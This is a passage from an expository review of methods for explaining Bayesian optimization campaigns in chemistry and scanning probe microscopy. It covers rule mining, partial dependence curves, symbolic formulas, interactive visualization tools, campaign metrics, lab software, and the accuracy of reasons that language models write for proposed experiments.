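The cooler rule gives the chemist ranges to work in, but those ranges form a box that includes combinations nobody sampled, such as 70 °C with 2.6% catalyst. If a high temperature and a lot of catalyst together spoil the product, the surrogate might predict a yield of 65% in that corner, well outside the rule's outcome. More samples reduce this problem when there are two parameters. With 11 parameters, a box has 2,048 corners, more than the 1,000 settings in the sample.

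### The pruning threshold does not measure uncertainty

The variance threshold applies to the spread of the predicted means and does not depend on σ. Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a way to make the clusters reflect uncertainty. They expect small, dense clusters where the surrogate is uncertain and larger ones where it is confident.

In the example, σ is about 10 in the hot region and about 2 in the cool one, but the predicted means vary less in the hot region. If the chemist lowered the threshold to 1, the program would split the cool cluster, where the surrogate's predictions have low uncertainty, and leave the hot one whole.

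Far from the data, the surrogate's predictions settle at its baseline, so a large unexplored region can easily pass the threshold as a single uniform cluster despite its large σ. A chemist therefore can't use the size of a rule's box to judge how reliable the surrogate's predictions are inside it.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the threshold on a function with added random noise. Pruning by variance separated the noisy points, while the usual method of cutting the tree by distance did not. A variance of means can detect noise because noise scatters the values themselves. The test did not cover flat predictions with a large σ.

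TNTRules does use the surrogate's uncertainty in two other places. The clustering uses σ to decide which settings to group, so it may keep well-explored and poorly explored settings apart. Each rule's outcome also includes 2σ on either side. Because the threshold limits how much the means can vary within a cluster, a very wide outcome mostly reflects uncertainty. The hot rule's range of 37 to 81% is therefore a reason to run an experiment there before relying on the rule.

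### How TNTRules performed

Chakraborty and colleagues compared TNTRules with three other ways of producing rules: decision rules, RuleXAI (a general package for explaining machine-learning models), and RX-BO, their group's earlier rule miner for Bayesian optimization. RX-BO also clusters the data, but it ignores uncertainty when clustering and does not look for several optima.

The researchers used three measures. Correctness is the share of points, drawn at random from within the rules' ranges, for which the surrogate's prediction falls within the rule's outcome, so it measures fidelity to the surrogate. Compactness is the number of rules, and fewer is better. Completeness is the number of parameters named in the longest rule divided by the number in the problem, and should equal 1.

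Five of the tests were standard mathematical functions with known optima. The others were hyperparameter problems, in which the optimizer chooses a neural network's settings, such as its learning rate, before training. These covered image classification and predicting house prices, with 6 or 11 parameters. Each cell below gives the number of rules, then the correctness.

| Problem | Decision rules | RuleXAI | RX-BO | TNTRules |
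|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booth function | 1,000; 0.92 | 12; 0.42 | 5; 0.97 | 1; 0.98 |
| Matyas function | 1,000; 0.90 | 50; 0.48 | 6; 0.97 | 1; 0.99 |
| Himmelblau function | 1,000; 0.98 | 35; 0.55 | 25; 0.94 | 4; 0.99 |
| Hölder table function | 1,000; 0.77 | 55; 0.41 | 12; 0.98 | 4; 0.98 |
| Cross-in-tray function | 1,000; 0.97 | 127; 0.99 | 9; 0.99 | 4; 0.99 |
| Simple network, digits | 141; 0.02 | 42; 0.01 | 62; 0.80 | 23; 0.85 |
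| Simple network, house prices | 154; 0.01 | 34; 0.01 | 34; 0.61 | 22; 0.82 |
| ResNet, digits | 1,000; 0.93 | 117; 0.86 | 55; 0.97 | 3; 1.00 |
| ResNet, photographs | 1,000; 0.98 | 106; 0.72 | 57; 0.99 | 12; 1.00 |
| Xception, digits | 56; 0.98 | 141; 0.99 | 69; 0.99 | 4; 1.00 |
| Xception, photographs | 977; 0.84 | 130; 0.14 | 21; 0.80 | 5; 0.81 |

TNTRules always produced the fewest rules, and its correctness was the highest or tied for the highest in every row but the last. There the decision rules scored 0.84 against 0.81, but it took 977 of them to do so. (The paper elsewhere swaps the TNTRules results for the two simple-network tasks, which does not affect the comparison.)

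The main improvement over RX-BO is the shorter list of rules, since RX-BO was usually close on correctness. That advantage depends partly on the weights in the interestingness score. When the researchers tried five other sets of weights on the house-price task, three gave more rules than RX-BO, although the rules were more correct than RX-BO's with all five.

Both methods scored exactly 1 on completeness throughout. TNTRules did so because each of its rules names every parameter once. The decision rules scored between 0.54 and 4.33, since some left parameters out and others listed the same parameter several times. Either fault would annoy an engineer who wants one range per parameter.

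A single rule that covered the whole search space, with an outcome wide enough to include every prediction, would score perfectly on all three measures and be useless. The location of the rules therefore matters too. This is easy to check on the test functions, where the number of rules matched the number of optima (one each for Booth and Matyas, and four each for the others). TNTRules gave a high rank to the optimum that the optimizer had found in four of the five cases, and a moderate rank on the Himmelblau function. Nobody knows where all the good settings are for the neural networks, so high correctness there is weaker evidence that the rules are useful.

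These results cover fidelity and length, not whether the rules help people. Chakraborty and colleagues used TNTRules explanations in a separate study with people cooking eggs.

### Curves with uncertainty bands

A rule gives the limits of a good region but not how the result changes inside it. A partial dependence curve shows this for one parameter. For each temperature t, the program computes the average prediction that Shapley values also use, with the temperature held at t:

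curve(t) = average of μ(t, other parameters)

In the impurity example, the curve would pass through 40 at the proposed temperature.

The average gives equal weight to regions that the optimizer explored thoroughly and regions that it barely visited. Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, show that this can make the curve misleading. They add a band around it, which for 95% confidence is

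curve(t) ± 1.96 s(t), where s²(t) = average of σ²(t, other parameters)

Unlike GP-SHAP, this formula doesn't account for errors partly canceling when they are averaged, so the band is conservative. Moosbauer and colleagues use the formula because it is less sensitive to a poorly chosen Gaussian process.

A wide band means the engineer should not trust the curve. To get a better one, Moosbauer and colleagues divide the search space into parts. The program chooses each split so that the surrogate's uncertainty follows a similar pattern within each part. For a batch size curve, for example, it might separate low learning rates from high ones. It then draws a new curve for the part that contains the best setting found.

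They tested this by tuning seven neural network settings on 35 classification tasks, with 30 runs per task and 200 evaluations per run. After six splits, the bands were on average 31 to 52% narrower, depending on the setting, and 51 to 62% narrower close to the best value. The curves also agreed better with the true ones, by 12 to 25% on average on a likelihood measure. The true curves were estimated with a model fitted to 2,000 evaluated configurations per task.

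In one of these runs, the true curve for the maximum number of units fell, meaning that larger networks made fewer errors, but the surrogate's curve for the whole space rose. An engineer who followed the surrogate's curve would have made the network smaller. The band around that curve was wide enough to cast doubt on it, but only the curve for the smaller region was reliable enough to use.

On an artificial function with three, five or eight parameters, three splits narrowed the bands by up to 37%. But in some cases where the optimizer had explored very little, the curve was slightly less accurate after splitting. A narrow band around a wrong curve is worse than a wide one because it gives the engineer less warning that the curve may be wrong.

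Averaging can also hide interactions. If more catalyst helps in a hot reaction but hurts in a cold one, the curve for catalyst may be almost flat. Plotting the individual predictions behind the average, or a surface for two parameters, can reveal the interaction.

### Formulas

A formula can describe several parameters at once and is easy to compare with theory. Segel, Graf and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Explanations for Hyperparameter Optimization*, obtain one by symbolic regression, which searches for an expression made of ordinary mathematical operations. The search starts with many random formulas, keeps those that fit best, and changes or recombines them to make new ones. It scores each formula by

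score = prediction error + ζ × number of operations

and prefers low scores. The user sets ζ. A large value gives short, rough formulas, and a small value gives longer, more accurate ones. Segel and colleagues suggest starting with a large value and lowering it until the gain in accuracy no longer justifies the extra length.

They also measured how much the choice of data matters, using 40 combinations of a machine-learning model and a dataset. They fitted formulas separately to the 140 settings from the run, to random settings that they evaluated, and to 400 random settings with results predicted by the surrogate, which is also how TNTRules gets its data. The table gives the formulas' average error in predicting the machine-learning model's error rate.

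| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Formula from the run's own data | 0.041 |
| Formula from random settings, evaluated | 0.031 |
| Formula from random settings, predicted by the surrogate | 0.027 |
| Straight-line model from the same surrogate predictions | 0.050 |
| The surrogate itself | 0.020 |

The surrogate's predictions appear to be better training data than real evaluations only because of two combinations with very unstable fits. Without those two, the averages for the three kinds of formula are about 0.033, 0.026 and 0.028, and real evaluations are slightly better, as expected. The run's own data are still the worst of the three, which supports the decision to sample the surrogate evenly.

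A short formula can look more like a law than it is. For one neural network, Segel and colleagues obtained two formulas from the same data by starting the search from different random numbers. They relate the error rate to the batch size and to a setting α, which penalizes large weights in the network:

error = 0.078 × exp((α / batch size)^¼)

error = 0.104 × √|sin α| + 0.07

At α = 0.1 and a batch size of 64, the two formulas give error rates of 9.5% and 10.3%. They agree fairly well within the tested range, although one contains a sine and omits the batch size. An engineer could use either to estimate a result, but it would be a mistake to read physical meaning into the sine. A separate analysis confirmed that α mattered more than the batch size, so the features that recur across several searches are probably the ones to trust.

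The method also works only with numerical parameters, so it could not handle a choice of solvent or reagent, as in the Mitsunobu campaign, unless someone described each option with numbers.

### Asking which settings reach a target

Engineers sometimes start from the result they want. *Counterfactual User Guidance for Improving Transparent Hyperparameter Tuning* (Manai, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding settings that should reach a target score within the user's constraints, such as the amount of training data. Unlike the other methods, it fits a new model to the log of the finished run and searches that model for the settings. The researchers then retrain the real classifier with those settings to check the prediction.

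The results show that such a model can be unreliable. On income data, the settings from one search program had an average predicted score of 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1, and achieved 0.72. On bank marketing data, the same program's settings had a predicted score of 0.67 but achieved 0.86. On a breast cancer task, a different search program's settings had a predicted score of about 0.50 but achieved zero.

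Manai and colleagues attribute the better results on the income data to a log that covered good and bad settings more evenly. The other logs, with 4,000 to 7,000 trials each, had large gaps because the optimizer kept returning to settings that worked. So even a large log can have the bias that makes a run's own data unsuitable for TNTRules. Retraining is an effective check when it takes minutes, but an engineer with a real machine may be able to run only one or two such tests.

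### Why a map of the space does not explain the choice

These rules, curves and formulas describe the predicted results across the search space. Moosbauer and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what the system has learned and is only as accurate as the surrogate. Even when the descriptions are accurate, they don't explain why the optimizer chose any particular experiment, because none of these methods uses the acquisition function.

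In the yield example, an optimizer that scores the six settings by μ + 2σ would choose R, at 70 °C, which scores 90 against 81 for T and U. With μ + 4σ, it would choose U, at 97 °C, which scores 103 against 96 for R. TNTRules would produce the same two rules in both cases because the surrogate is the same. A chemist with only the rules could not tell whether the optimizer would next refine the cool region or explore the hot one.

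Moosbauer and colleagues suggest that dividing the search space as they do can help users see how the optimizer balanced exploration and exploitation. Narrow bands show where the experiments were concentrated, but different selection strategies could produce them. A selector that favored high predicted yields could leave the same pattern as one that had a large exploration bonus but used a surrogate that was overconfident elsewhere. Experiments that a chemist added by hand would also narrow the bands.

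One could draw a partial dependence curve for the acquisition score instead of the predicted result, using the surrogate from the round being explained. This curve would show what the selector favored, and it could rise where the curve for predicted yield falls. A scientist needs it to understand why the optimizer proposed an experiment, but the yield curve is the right one for an engineer adjusting a finished process.

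## Following a campaign in interactive tools for chemists and microscopists

A curve of the acquisition score or a set of Shapley values explains a single choice. A campaign can still go wrong even when every choice has a sound explanation, for example if the optimizer skips the same group of solvents in every round. Chemists and microscopists have therefore built tools that show the whole series of experiments and the surrogate's predictions at each stage.

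### The map and the table in CIME4R

Humer and colleagues designed CIME4R, an open-source program with a web interface, around four tasks. Chemists should be able to:

- get an overview of the possible recipes and see which ones they have already tried
- follow how the results and predictions change from round to round
- find the settings, or combinations of settings, that lead to high or low yields
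- see which parameters drive a prediction, and whether a chemist would expect them to.

For the overview, CIME4R uses standard methods such as t-SNE to draw a flat map that places similar recipes close together. Dots mark the recipes the chemist has selected for a closer look, and hexagonal tiles behind them summarize all possible recipes. The chemist can color the tiles by predicted yield, for instance, or by acquisition value to see where the optimizer is likely to sample next. A slider moves the map from round to round. Small changes are easy to miss this way, so the program can also show several rounds side by side.

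The designers first tried a smooth heatmap that filled the gaps between recipes with calculated values. They rejected it because it suggested data where there were none, and gradual changes between recipes that might not exist. Nothing lies halfway between two solvents, so a color gradient between them has no chemical meaning.

Tiles can also mislead, depending on how they summarize their contents. If a tile covers 20 recipes, one with an acquisition value of 90 and the rest with 50, the average is only 52. The tile looks unremarkable even though it contains the recipe that the optimizer will propose. CIME4R lets the user choose the maximum instead of the average, which is better for finding the next proposal.

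A tile can also show a prediction and its uncertainty together. CIME4R offers a color scale with many distinct colors for confident predictions and only a few for uncertain ones. Two regions with predicted yields of 50% and 60% look different if σ is small but similar if σ is large. This stops chemists from reading too much into poorly supported predictions. The scale also makes unexplored regions look alike, so someone deciding where to explore may prefer to color the map by uncertainty alone.

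A table below the map has one row per recipe. In each row, a strip of colored cells shows how the recipe's acquisition value changed over the rounds, and a line with a band around it shows how the predicted yield and its uncertainty changed. Chemists can sort and group the rows, or compare two groups of experiments, such as those from rounds 2 and 5, to see which settings differ most.

### What four chemists found with it

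Four experts in reaction optimization, three of them authors of the paper, tried CIME4R in three case studies. Each worked independently.

In the first study, the chemists used no optimizer and explored 792 measured results for a Buchwald-Hartwig reaction, which joins a nitrogen compound to a carbon ring. The map showed nine clusters, one for each combination of three starting materials and three bases, and each cluster split into four by ligand, the molecule that tunes the metal catalyst. The chemists quickly saw that the chloride starting material gave lower yields than the bromide or iodide. They still looked for the best conditions for the chloride, since it might be cheaper or easier to buy, and found a ligand that worked well with all three bases.

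In the second study, they reviewed a campaign by EDBO, the program from Doyle's laboratory, on a direct arylation reaction with 1,728 possible recipes. The campaign had eight rounds of five experiments each.

| Round | What EDBO tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Five random recipes | The ligand tBPh-CPhos did best |
| 1 to 3 | Mostly recipes close to the best so far, with tBPh-CPhos | Yields of 67 to 89% with the best solvent and base |
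| 4 | One more recipe with tBPh-CPhos and four with other ligands, in the same solvent and with the same base | A better ligand, CgMe-PPh |
| 5 to 7 | Recipes with CgMe-PPh | A yield of 100% |

EDBO dropped tBPh-CPhos, its first good ligand, from four of its five recipes in round 4, although rounds 1 to 3 alone might have suggested that it was stuck on that ligand. Humer and colleagues suggest that it moved on because it had learned enough about tBPh-CPhos. They point to the model's lower uncertainty and to the one round 4 recipe that still used the ligand, which gave 77% against a prediction of 67%. The lower uncertainty could explain the switch, but the 77% result could not, because EDBO had already chosen the other four recipes when that result came in.

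Expected improvement, the kind of rule that EDBO uses, can produce such a switch without any instruction to change ligands. Suppose the best yield so far is 89%. A recipe with the familiar ligand has a predicted yield of 80% and a σ of 3, while one with an untested ligand has a predicted yield of 65% and a σ of 15. Their expected improvements are about 0.001 and 0.35, so the rule ranks the untested ligand far higher. These numbers are invented, but a chemist could compare the real acquisition values before round 4 in CIME4R.

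The Shapley values in the study explain EDBO's predictions, not its acquisition scores. In the early rounds, ligand, solvent and base raised the predicted yield, while temperature and concentration had little effect. After round 4, the contribution of tBPh-CPhos turned negative and that of CgMe-PPh became strongly positive. The contribution of tBPh-CPhos can turn negative when the surrogate starts to predict higher yields from the alternatives, even though tBPh-CPhos itself had not become any worse.

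The chemists also used the final model to examine conditions beyond the best recipe. It predicted yields above 90% only with CgMe-PPh, combined with either of two solvents and a base that depended on the solvent. Most of the available temperatures and concentrations would work, which suggests that the process would tolerate some variation. The map showed three separate peaks, which would give the chemists alternatives if the best recipe made the product difficult to isolate.

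For the third study, Humer and colleagues stopped the same campaign after round 4 and asked the chemists to choose the next five experiments. The map showed that predictions were very uncertain for three ligands EDBO had never tried, and every chemist chose to test at least one of them. The acquisition values were highest for CgMe-PPh with the solvent and base that had worked best, so the chemists also picked some recipes with that combination. EDBO's own next batch concentrated on CgMe-PPh and included none of the untested ligands.

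All four chemists felt they would have chosen differently without CIME4R, either by following their intuition throughout or by running whatever EDBO proposed. This is encouraging, but most of them had helped create the program, and nobody worked without it for comparison. The study compared the two approaches but not the yields of the batches, so it does not show who chose better. EDBO later reached 100% without the untested ligands, although nobody could have known that after round 4.

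Humer and colleagues think CIME4R's greatest limitation is probably its complexity. Users sometimes struggled even after being shown every feature, and they had to adjust each view separately to look at a particular round. The program also does not yet properly support campaigns with several objectives.

### Following a microscope that chooses where to measure

A chemist may have a day to think about the next batch, but an automated microscope chooses measurements too quickly for a person to approve each one. Its operator has to follow the experiment as a whole and change the strategy when necessary.

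*Post-Experiment Forensics and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions in Explainable Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy* (Liu, Ziatdinov and colleagues, 2023) presents ways to follow a campaign on a microscope that moves a fine probe over a surface. The sample was a thin film of lead titanate, a material with a built-in electric polarization that a voltage can reverse. The film consists of small regions called domains, each polarized in one direction. At any spot, the microscope can sweep the voltage up and down and record the film's response as a loop. The optimizer looked for spots where a chosen feature of the loop, such as its area, had the desired value.

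The microscope first takes an image of the whole area. The surrogate then learns to predict the loop's area from the small patch of image around each spot. A neural network compresses the patch, and a Gaussian process makes the prediction. Liu and colleagues ran their analysis on a film they had already measured at every point of a grid, so they could compare acquisition functions on the same sample and check the predictions. They proposed several indicators.

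| Indicator | What it shows | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Learning curve | The surrogate's average uncertainty after each step | During the experiment |
| Path on the image | Where the probe has measured, in order | During |
| Path among structures | Which kinds of local structure the probe has visited, out of all those in the image | During |
| Alternative target | What the same measurements reveal about another property | During |
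| Gap to the final model | How far each step's predictions were from those of the final surrogate | Complete only afterwards |
| Discovered features | What the measured patches have in common | Usually afterwards |

Liu and colleagues call the gap to the final model "regret", although in optimization this word usually means the gap between a chosen result and the best possible one. Their measure was noisy in their test, but it showed at which stage the surrogate learned most.

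The learning curves were clearer, with the surrogate learning faster under expected improvement or a confidence bound than under a rule that always measured the most uncertain spot. Srinivas and colleagues proved a guarantee for this last kind of rule, but it does not apply here because the neural network changed with each new measurement. With expected improvement, the curve also had a clear bend, which Liu and colleagues interpret as the discovery of a new type of behavior.

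The path on the image showed that the probe took many measurements along the boundaries between large domains and very few in the narrow stripes that covered most of the surface. The path among structures showed the same pattern under all three acquisition functions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the property of interest is weak in the stripes. That is plausible, but a lack of measurements is not evidence of a weak property, since an optimizer can also take few measurements in a region because of a poor early prediction. On a new sample, an operator could check by measuring a few stripes. The path can also reveal a faulty setup. For example, if the measurements are all in one part of the image, the sample may be tilted, so that the optimizer is following the tilt and not the material.

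The alternative target is possible because the microscope stores the whole loop, not just its area. Liu and colleagues used the spots that the optimizer had chosen for loop area to train surrogates for two other properties. The predictions for the loop's height improved in much the same way as those for its area, probably because both depend on how strongly polarized the material remains without a voltage. The predictions for the voltage needed to reverse the polarization developed somewhat differently. A chemist could similarly keep the full analysis of each reaction mixture, in case an impurity later matters more than the yield.

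If the indicators look wrong, the operator can pause the experiment and change the target, the acquisition function or the weight on uncertainty, or add random measurements. The algorithm then resumes choosing individual spots.

### When uncertainty does not fall

A later study shows why such intervention can be necessary. Pratiush, Funakubo and colleagues (2024) found in *Scientific Exploration with Expert Knowledge (SEEK) in Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy* that the standard method kept measuring domains whose polarization lies flat in the film. In this mode, the microscope detects only polarization pointing out of the film, so the loops from flat domains are closed and contain little useful information.

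Pratiush and colleagues think the optimizer kept returning to these domains because its uncertainty there stayed high. The signal there is hard to predict from the image, so further measurements hardly improve the predictions. An explanation of any single proposal would correctly describe it as exploration. Exploration should reduce the uncertainty if the surrogate is learning, and only a series of proposals shows that this isn't happening.

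The researchers tried two remedies. One limited the candidates to structures that experts consider interesting, either domains with out-of-plane polarization or the walls between domains. The other added a second model to predict how closely the loop at each spot would resemble a good example. This prediction was then used to adjust the acquisition score. The table gives the share of measurements that produced a clearly open loop.

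| Method | Previously recorded data | Live microscope |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3% | 17% |
| Second model predicts loop quality | 10% | 48% |
| Only out-of-plane domains | 34% | 22% |
| Only domain walls | Not tested | 57% |

All the remedies helped, but the one that worked best on recorded data made little difference on the live microscope. The measure is also biased towards them, because they steer the probe to places where experts already expect open loops. Pratiush and colleagues point out that an unusual loop may be a sign of new physics. A model that avoids such loops could therefore prevent a discovery, although the operator can also use the model to find places that need a closer look.

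### Putting numbers on a campaign

Maps and paths rely on a person noticing a pattern, whereas *Building Trust in Black-box Optimization* (Nezami and Anahideh, 2026) proposes measures that a program can calculate in each round. Some describe a single proposal, for example by its distance from earlier experiments. Others describe how varied a batch is, how quickly the whole process is improving, or how much its final result varies between runs. Others measure each parameter's importance, including its separate effects on exploration and exploitation. Several of the measures need only a list of the experiments, so they work with any selector, fixed or learned.

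Two of these measures are easy to calculate by hand. Coverage is the range of a parameter that the campaign has tried, divided by the range allowed. Batch distance is the average distance from each new recipe in the batch to the nearest earlier one.

Suppose a chemist can vary the temperature from 40 to 120 °C and the catalyst from 0 to 10%. The first four recipes are 60 °C with 2% catalyst, 64 °C with 4%, 68 °C with 3%, and 80 °C with 6%. Then

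temperature coverage = (80 − 60) / (120 − 40) = 0.25

catalyst coverage = (6 − 2) / (10 − 0) = 0.40

and the average is about 0.33. The program now proposes two recipes, 72 °C with 3% and 112 °C with 9%. To compare degrees with percentages, the chemist rescales both parameters to run from 0 to 1. The first proposal is then 0.05 away from the nearest earlier recipe, and the second is 0.5 away:

batch distance = (0.05 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.275

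After both experiments, the average coverage rises to about 0.68.

The batch distance doesn't show that one recipe refines an earlier result while the other explores, since two recipes each 0.275 away would give the same number. Coverage has a more serious weakness because it treats each parameter separately. Two experiments, one at 40 °C without catalyst and one at 120 °C with 10% catalyst, would give perfect coverage, but the chemist would know nothing about a hot reaction with little catalyst.

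Another measure, which is supposed to combine exploration and exploitation, needs care. For each recipe, Nezami and Anahideh multiply two differences:

(reference μ − μ) × (reference σ² − σ²)

Lower results are better here, and the reference values are worse than any the optimizer should encounter. The formula gives higher values when σ is small, so it gives lower values to the uncertain recipes that exploration is meant to try. A user would have to reverse the sign of the exploration measure before interpreting a high value as a good balance.

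Nezami and Anahideh used the measures to compare expected improvement with a confidence bound. In a task with 14 parameters, where two robot hands push objects towards a goal, the confidence bound found better solutions. In the later rounds, its batches were more varied and farther from earlier experiments, so the researchers attribute its success to more exploration. On a mathematical function with six parameters, the confidence bound again did better, but expected improvement explored more. The measures therefore describe what each optimizer did, but more exploration is not good or bad in itself. The researchers did not test whether the measures would help engineers.

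### Sound choices that add up to a gap

A hypothetical campaign shows how a problem can build up over several rounds. The program scores recipes by μ + 2σ and chooses one per round, always one with a moderate temperature.

| Round | μ of the chosen recipe | σ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 9 | 76 |
| 2 | 66 | 6 | 78 |
| 3 | 71 | 3 | 77 |
| 4 | 72 | 2 | 76 |

Nobody has tested the hot recipes, so their predictions stay at the baseline of 50 with a σ of 12, which gives a score of 74. The chosen recipe scores higher in every round, so an explanation of any one round would be correct.

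Over the four rounds, the program has gone from exploring to refining. Uncertainty contributed 18 points to the score in round 1 and only 4 in round 4. The predicted yield has almost stopped rising, and a chemist might reasonably end the campaign here, like the players who stopped early in Doyle's game. A map colored by uncertainty would show the same untested region in every round.

Leaving the hot recipes untested may be the right decision. The surrogate gives each one only about a 3% chance of a true yield above 72%. But this estimate depends heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of 53 and nothing else changed, the hot recipes would have scored 77 and the program would have tried one in round 1. The chemist can now use knowledge of how the reaction behaves when hot to decide whether one experiment is worth running.

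### What laboratory software offers

Laboratories that use standard packages can already get much of the information for such a review. One such package is BayBE, open-source software for planning experiments that the German company Merck KGaA maintains. Its user guide *Campaigns* describes commands that return the predicted mean and standard deviation (σ) for each proposed recipe. In an example with two objectives, yield and selectivity, the program may have chosen one recipe because its predicted selectivity had a σ of 12.4, the highest in the batch. The recipe's predicted yield, only 56% with a σ of 2.3, seems a poor reason to run it.

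BayBE can also calculate the acquisition value of each recipe and score the same batch with a different acquisition function, such as a confidence bound or one based on uncertainty alone. A chemist can then see whether a proposal depends on the scoring rule, as it did for recipes A and B in the yield example.

Batches need a different kind of explanation because BayBE's main optimizer chooses the recipes in a batch together. A batch of three may not be part of the batch of five that it would propose from the same data. A larger batch leaves more room for risky recipes because only one recipe in the batch has to succeed. A risky recipe's own score may therefore look too low to justify including it, so the package also scores the whole batch. For the same reason, the guide strongly advises against requesting a large batch and running only part of it.

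BayBE's *Insights* offers Shapley values, LIME and a related method for assessing parameter importance. All of them explain the surrogate's predictions, not the acquisition score. The guide warns that importances can be unreliable with the small datasets typical of Bayesian optimization, and suggests recalculating them on subsets of the data to check whether they are stable.

Ax, an open-source package from Meta, uses expected improvement by default. Its charts show progress over time, trade-offs between objectives, the effects of one or two parameters, and the sensitivity of the results to each parameter (Meta, 2025). Users can request a standard overview instead of choosing charts. In Meta's *Source code for ax.service.utils.report_utils*, the caption for an importance chart includes a warning that a parameter with low importance may still need tuning.

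Interactive views from ax-js separate a parameter's own effect from its total effect, which includes interactions. If the two differ widely, the parameter's best setting depends on the other parameters. The views also include a test in which the surrogate predicts each experiment's result from all the other experiments. Repeating this test every few rounds would show whether the surrogate's predictions are becoming more accurate or only less uncertain.

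The commercial statistics program JMP gives the user more control over which experiments to run. JMP's *The Bayesian Optimization Report* (2025) describes plots that compare predictions with measured results for every objective. *Bayesian Optimization Batch Customizer* (2025) describes a tool that lets the user move through the settings, look at the acquisition function and add recipes to the next batch by hand. The batch may then contain both the program's proposals and the chemist's own, and anyone who reviews the campaign later will need to know which recipes the chemist added.

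The user may also have to save the campaign's history. Meta's *Source code for ax.service.utils.analysis_base* includes an option to save each analysis, but only if the user has set up a database. BayBE can write a campaign to a file between rounds. Keeping a dated copy from each round, instead of overwriting the file, makes it much easier for the chemist to find out later what the program predicted when it proposed an experiment.

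## Reasons written by language models

Chemists have to work out for themselves what charts and maps mean for the next experiment. A language model can put this into a sentence, for instance that a recipe is worth testing because its yield is uncertain. How far to believe the sentence depends on whether the language model reworded an explanation that another program computed, commented on a recipe that a standard optimizer proposed, or helped to choose the recipe.

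### Putting a computed explanation into words

In the egg-cooking study, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 only to word the explanations. TNTRules had already identified which settings of a virtual egg cooker to keep stable and which ranges to try for the others. GPT-4 put this into a fixed template, with one sentence for the stable settings and one for the ranges to fine-tune. The researchers then checked the text by hand.

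This check is easy because every parameter and number in the text should also appear in the rule. But accurate text has the same limits as the rule, which doesn't explain why the optimizer chose an experiment. Rewording can also lose information. The template leaves out the predicted result and its uncertainty, so it would make the cool and hot rules from the earlier yield example sound equally reliable, although the hot rule's predicted range was much wider.

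### BORA

*Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)* (Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model much more influence. BORA combines a standard expected-improvement optimizer with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The user fills in an "experiment card" that describes the goal, the parameters and any constraints, and the language model suggests five starting experiments. The optimizer then chooses experiments until progress stalls, which with ten parameters initially means seven steps in a row with too little improvement. If the language model's earlier suggestions did well, BORA consults it sooner.

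The next step depends on how the surrogate's average uncertainty over 5,000 random points compares with the highest σ recorded so far at any of those points.

| Average σ as a share of the highest | Next step |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | The optimizer continues alone |
| 30 to 50% | The optimizer offers five candidates and the language model picks two |
| Above 50% | The language model proposes its own experiments |

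When the language model intervenes, it receives all the results and its own earlier comments. It writes a comment on the campaign's progress and a list of hypotheses, each with a rationale, a confidence level and a recipe to test. The scientist gets no such comment on experiments that the optimizer chooses alone.

The chemistry test searched about 98 million possible recipes for a ten-ingredient mixture that produces hydrogen under light. A model fitted to 1,119 real measurements was used in place of laboratory experiments. BORA's cumulative regret, which adds up the gaps between its results and the best possible one, was 47% lower than that of ColaBO, a method that starts from a fixed guess about the optimum. GPT-4o-mini supplied that guess too, so the test does not compare BORA with expert chemists. Across six tasks, BORA did significantly better than HypBO, which uses fixed hypotheses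 (p = 0.02), but not significantly better than ColaBO (p = 0.20).

BORA's comments can be less reliable than these results suggest. In one published example, the language model was given the results of 26 hydrogen experiments. Its comment correctly gave the best result, 18.24 µmol per hour, and the amounts of the two main ingredients, though in the wrong units. It then recommended a mixture containing the surfactant SDS, which it said might improve dispersion and charge transfer. The 26 results included the same mixture with twice as much SDS, which had produced only 0.81 µmol per hour. The comment didn't mention this earlier failure, which a chemist would want to know about even though less SDS might work better.

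In BORA, the language model comes closest to commenting on a standard optimizer's proposals when it picks two of the optimizer's five candidates. The prompt template for this step includes the data, the earlier comments and the candidates, but not the candidates' predicted results, uncertainties or acquisition scores. The language model can therefore give general reasons for choosing a candidate, but it has no information about why the optimizer proposed it.

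In one example from a solar panel simulation, the comment recommended steep panels, but then picked two candidates tilted at only 28° and 30° because such settings had not been tested much. It described one candidate's 2.79 kW as "increased capacity", although the best panel so far had 20 kW. Expected improvement may have been high for these candidates because of their uncertainty, but a reader can't tell from the comment.

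Cissé and colleagues also warn that the language model's reasoning can vary considerably even with identical prompts. A scientist who asked twice might get two different reasons from the same data.

### Reasoning BO

In every round of *Reasoning BO* (Yang, Ge and colleagues, 2025), the optimizer proposes five candidates and a language model picks three. The model's input includes the results, its earlier hypotheses and notes the system stored from previous rounds. For the scientist, it writes a comment of about 200 words and three to five hypotheses, each with a rationale and a confidence level. It also writes a report at the end.

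The researchers tested it on direct arylation, the type of reaction in the EDBO case study, with a budget of 30 experiments and ten repeats. The average final yield was 94.39%, compared with 76.60% for ordinary BO. The size of the early advantage is less clear. The text gives first-round yields of 66.08% and 21.62%, but a table of early performance gives 60.07% and 43.62%. The abstract compares 60.7% with 25.2%, which the table lists as the yield for an evolutionary algorithm. Part of the advantage came from the language model's starting recipes, since ordinary BO also did better when it began with them.

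The published examples contain errors that a chemist could catch. One comment attributes a yield of 91.32% to the solvent pyridine, but the formula next to the name is for dimethylformamide (DMF), a different solvent. According to another comment, the best yield came at a low concentration and 90 °C, but according to a hypothesis in the same response, it came at a high concentration and an elevated temperature. The hypothesis includes a proposed recipe based on those conditions.

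Mistakes in these reasons can affect later experiments as well as mislead the reader, because some systems use the text as an input to the next choice. Reasoning BO includes earlier hypotheses in its prompts and stores notes from its reasoning after other language models check them. BORA also feeds its comments back to the language model.

### What a chemist can check

Suppose a language model recommends an untested solvent at 70 °C and writes: "The uncertainty here is four times as high as at the best point. This solvent is chemically promising."

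The chemist can check the first sentence by using the surrogate to compute σ at both points. The sentence is true if σ is 8 at the proposed recipe and 2 at the best one, but false if σ at the proposed recipe is 3, in which case the chemist should doubt the recommendation.

The chemist cannot check the second sentence, because even if the yield is low, the solvent may still be promising at another temperature. A more specific reason would help, such as that the solvent dissolves the base better than the current solvent does. The chemist could look that up or test it in a few minutes.

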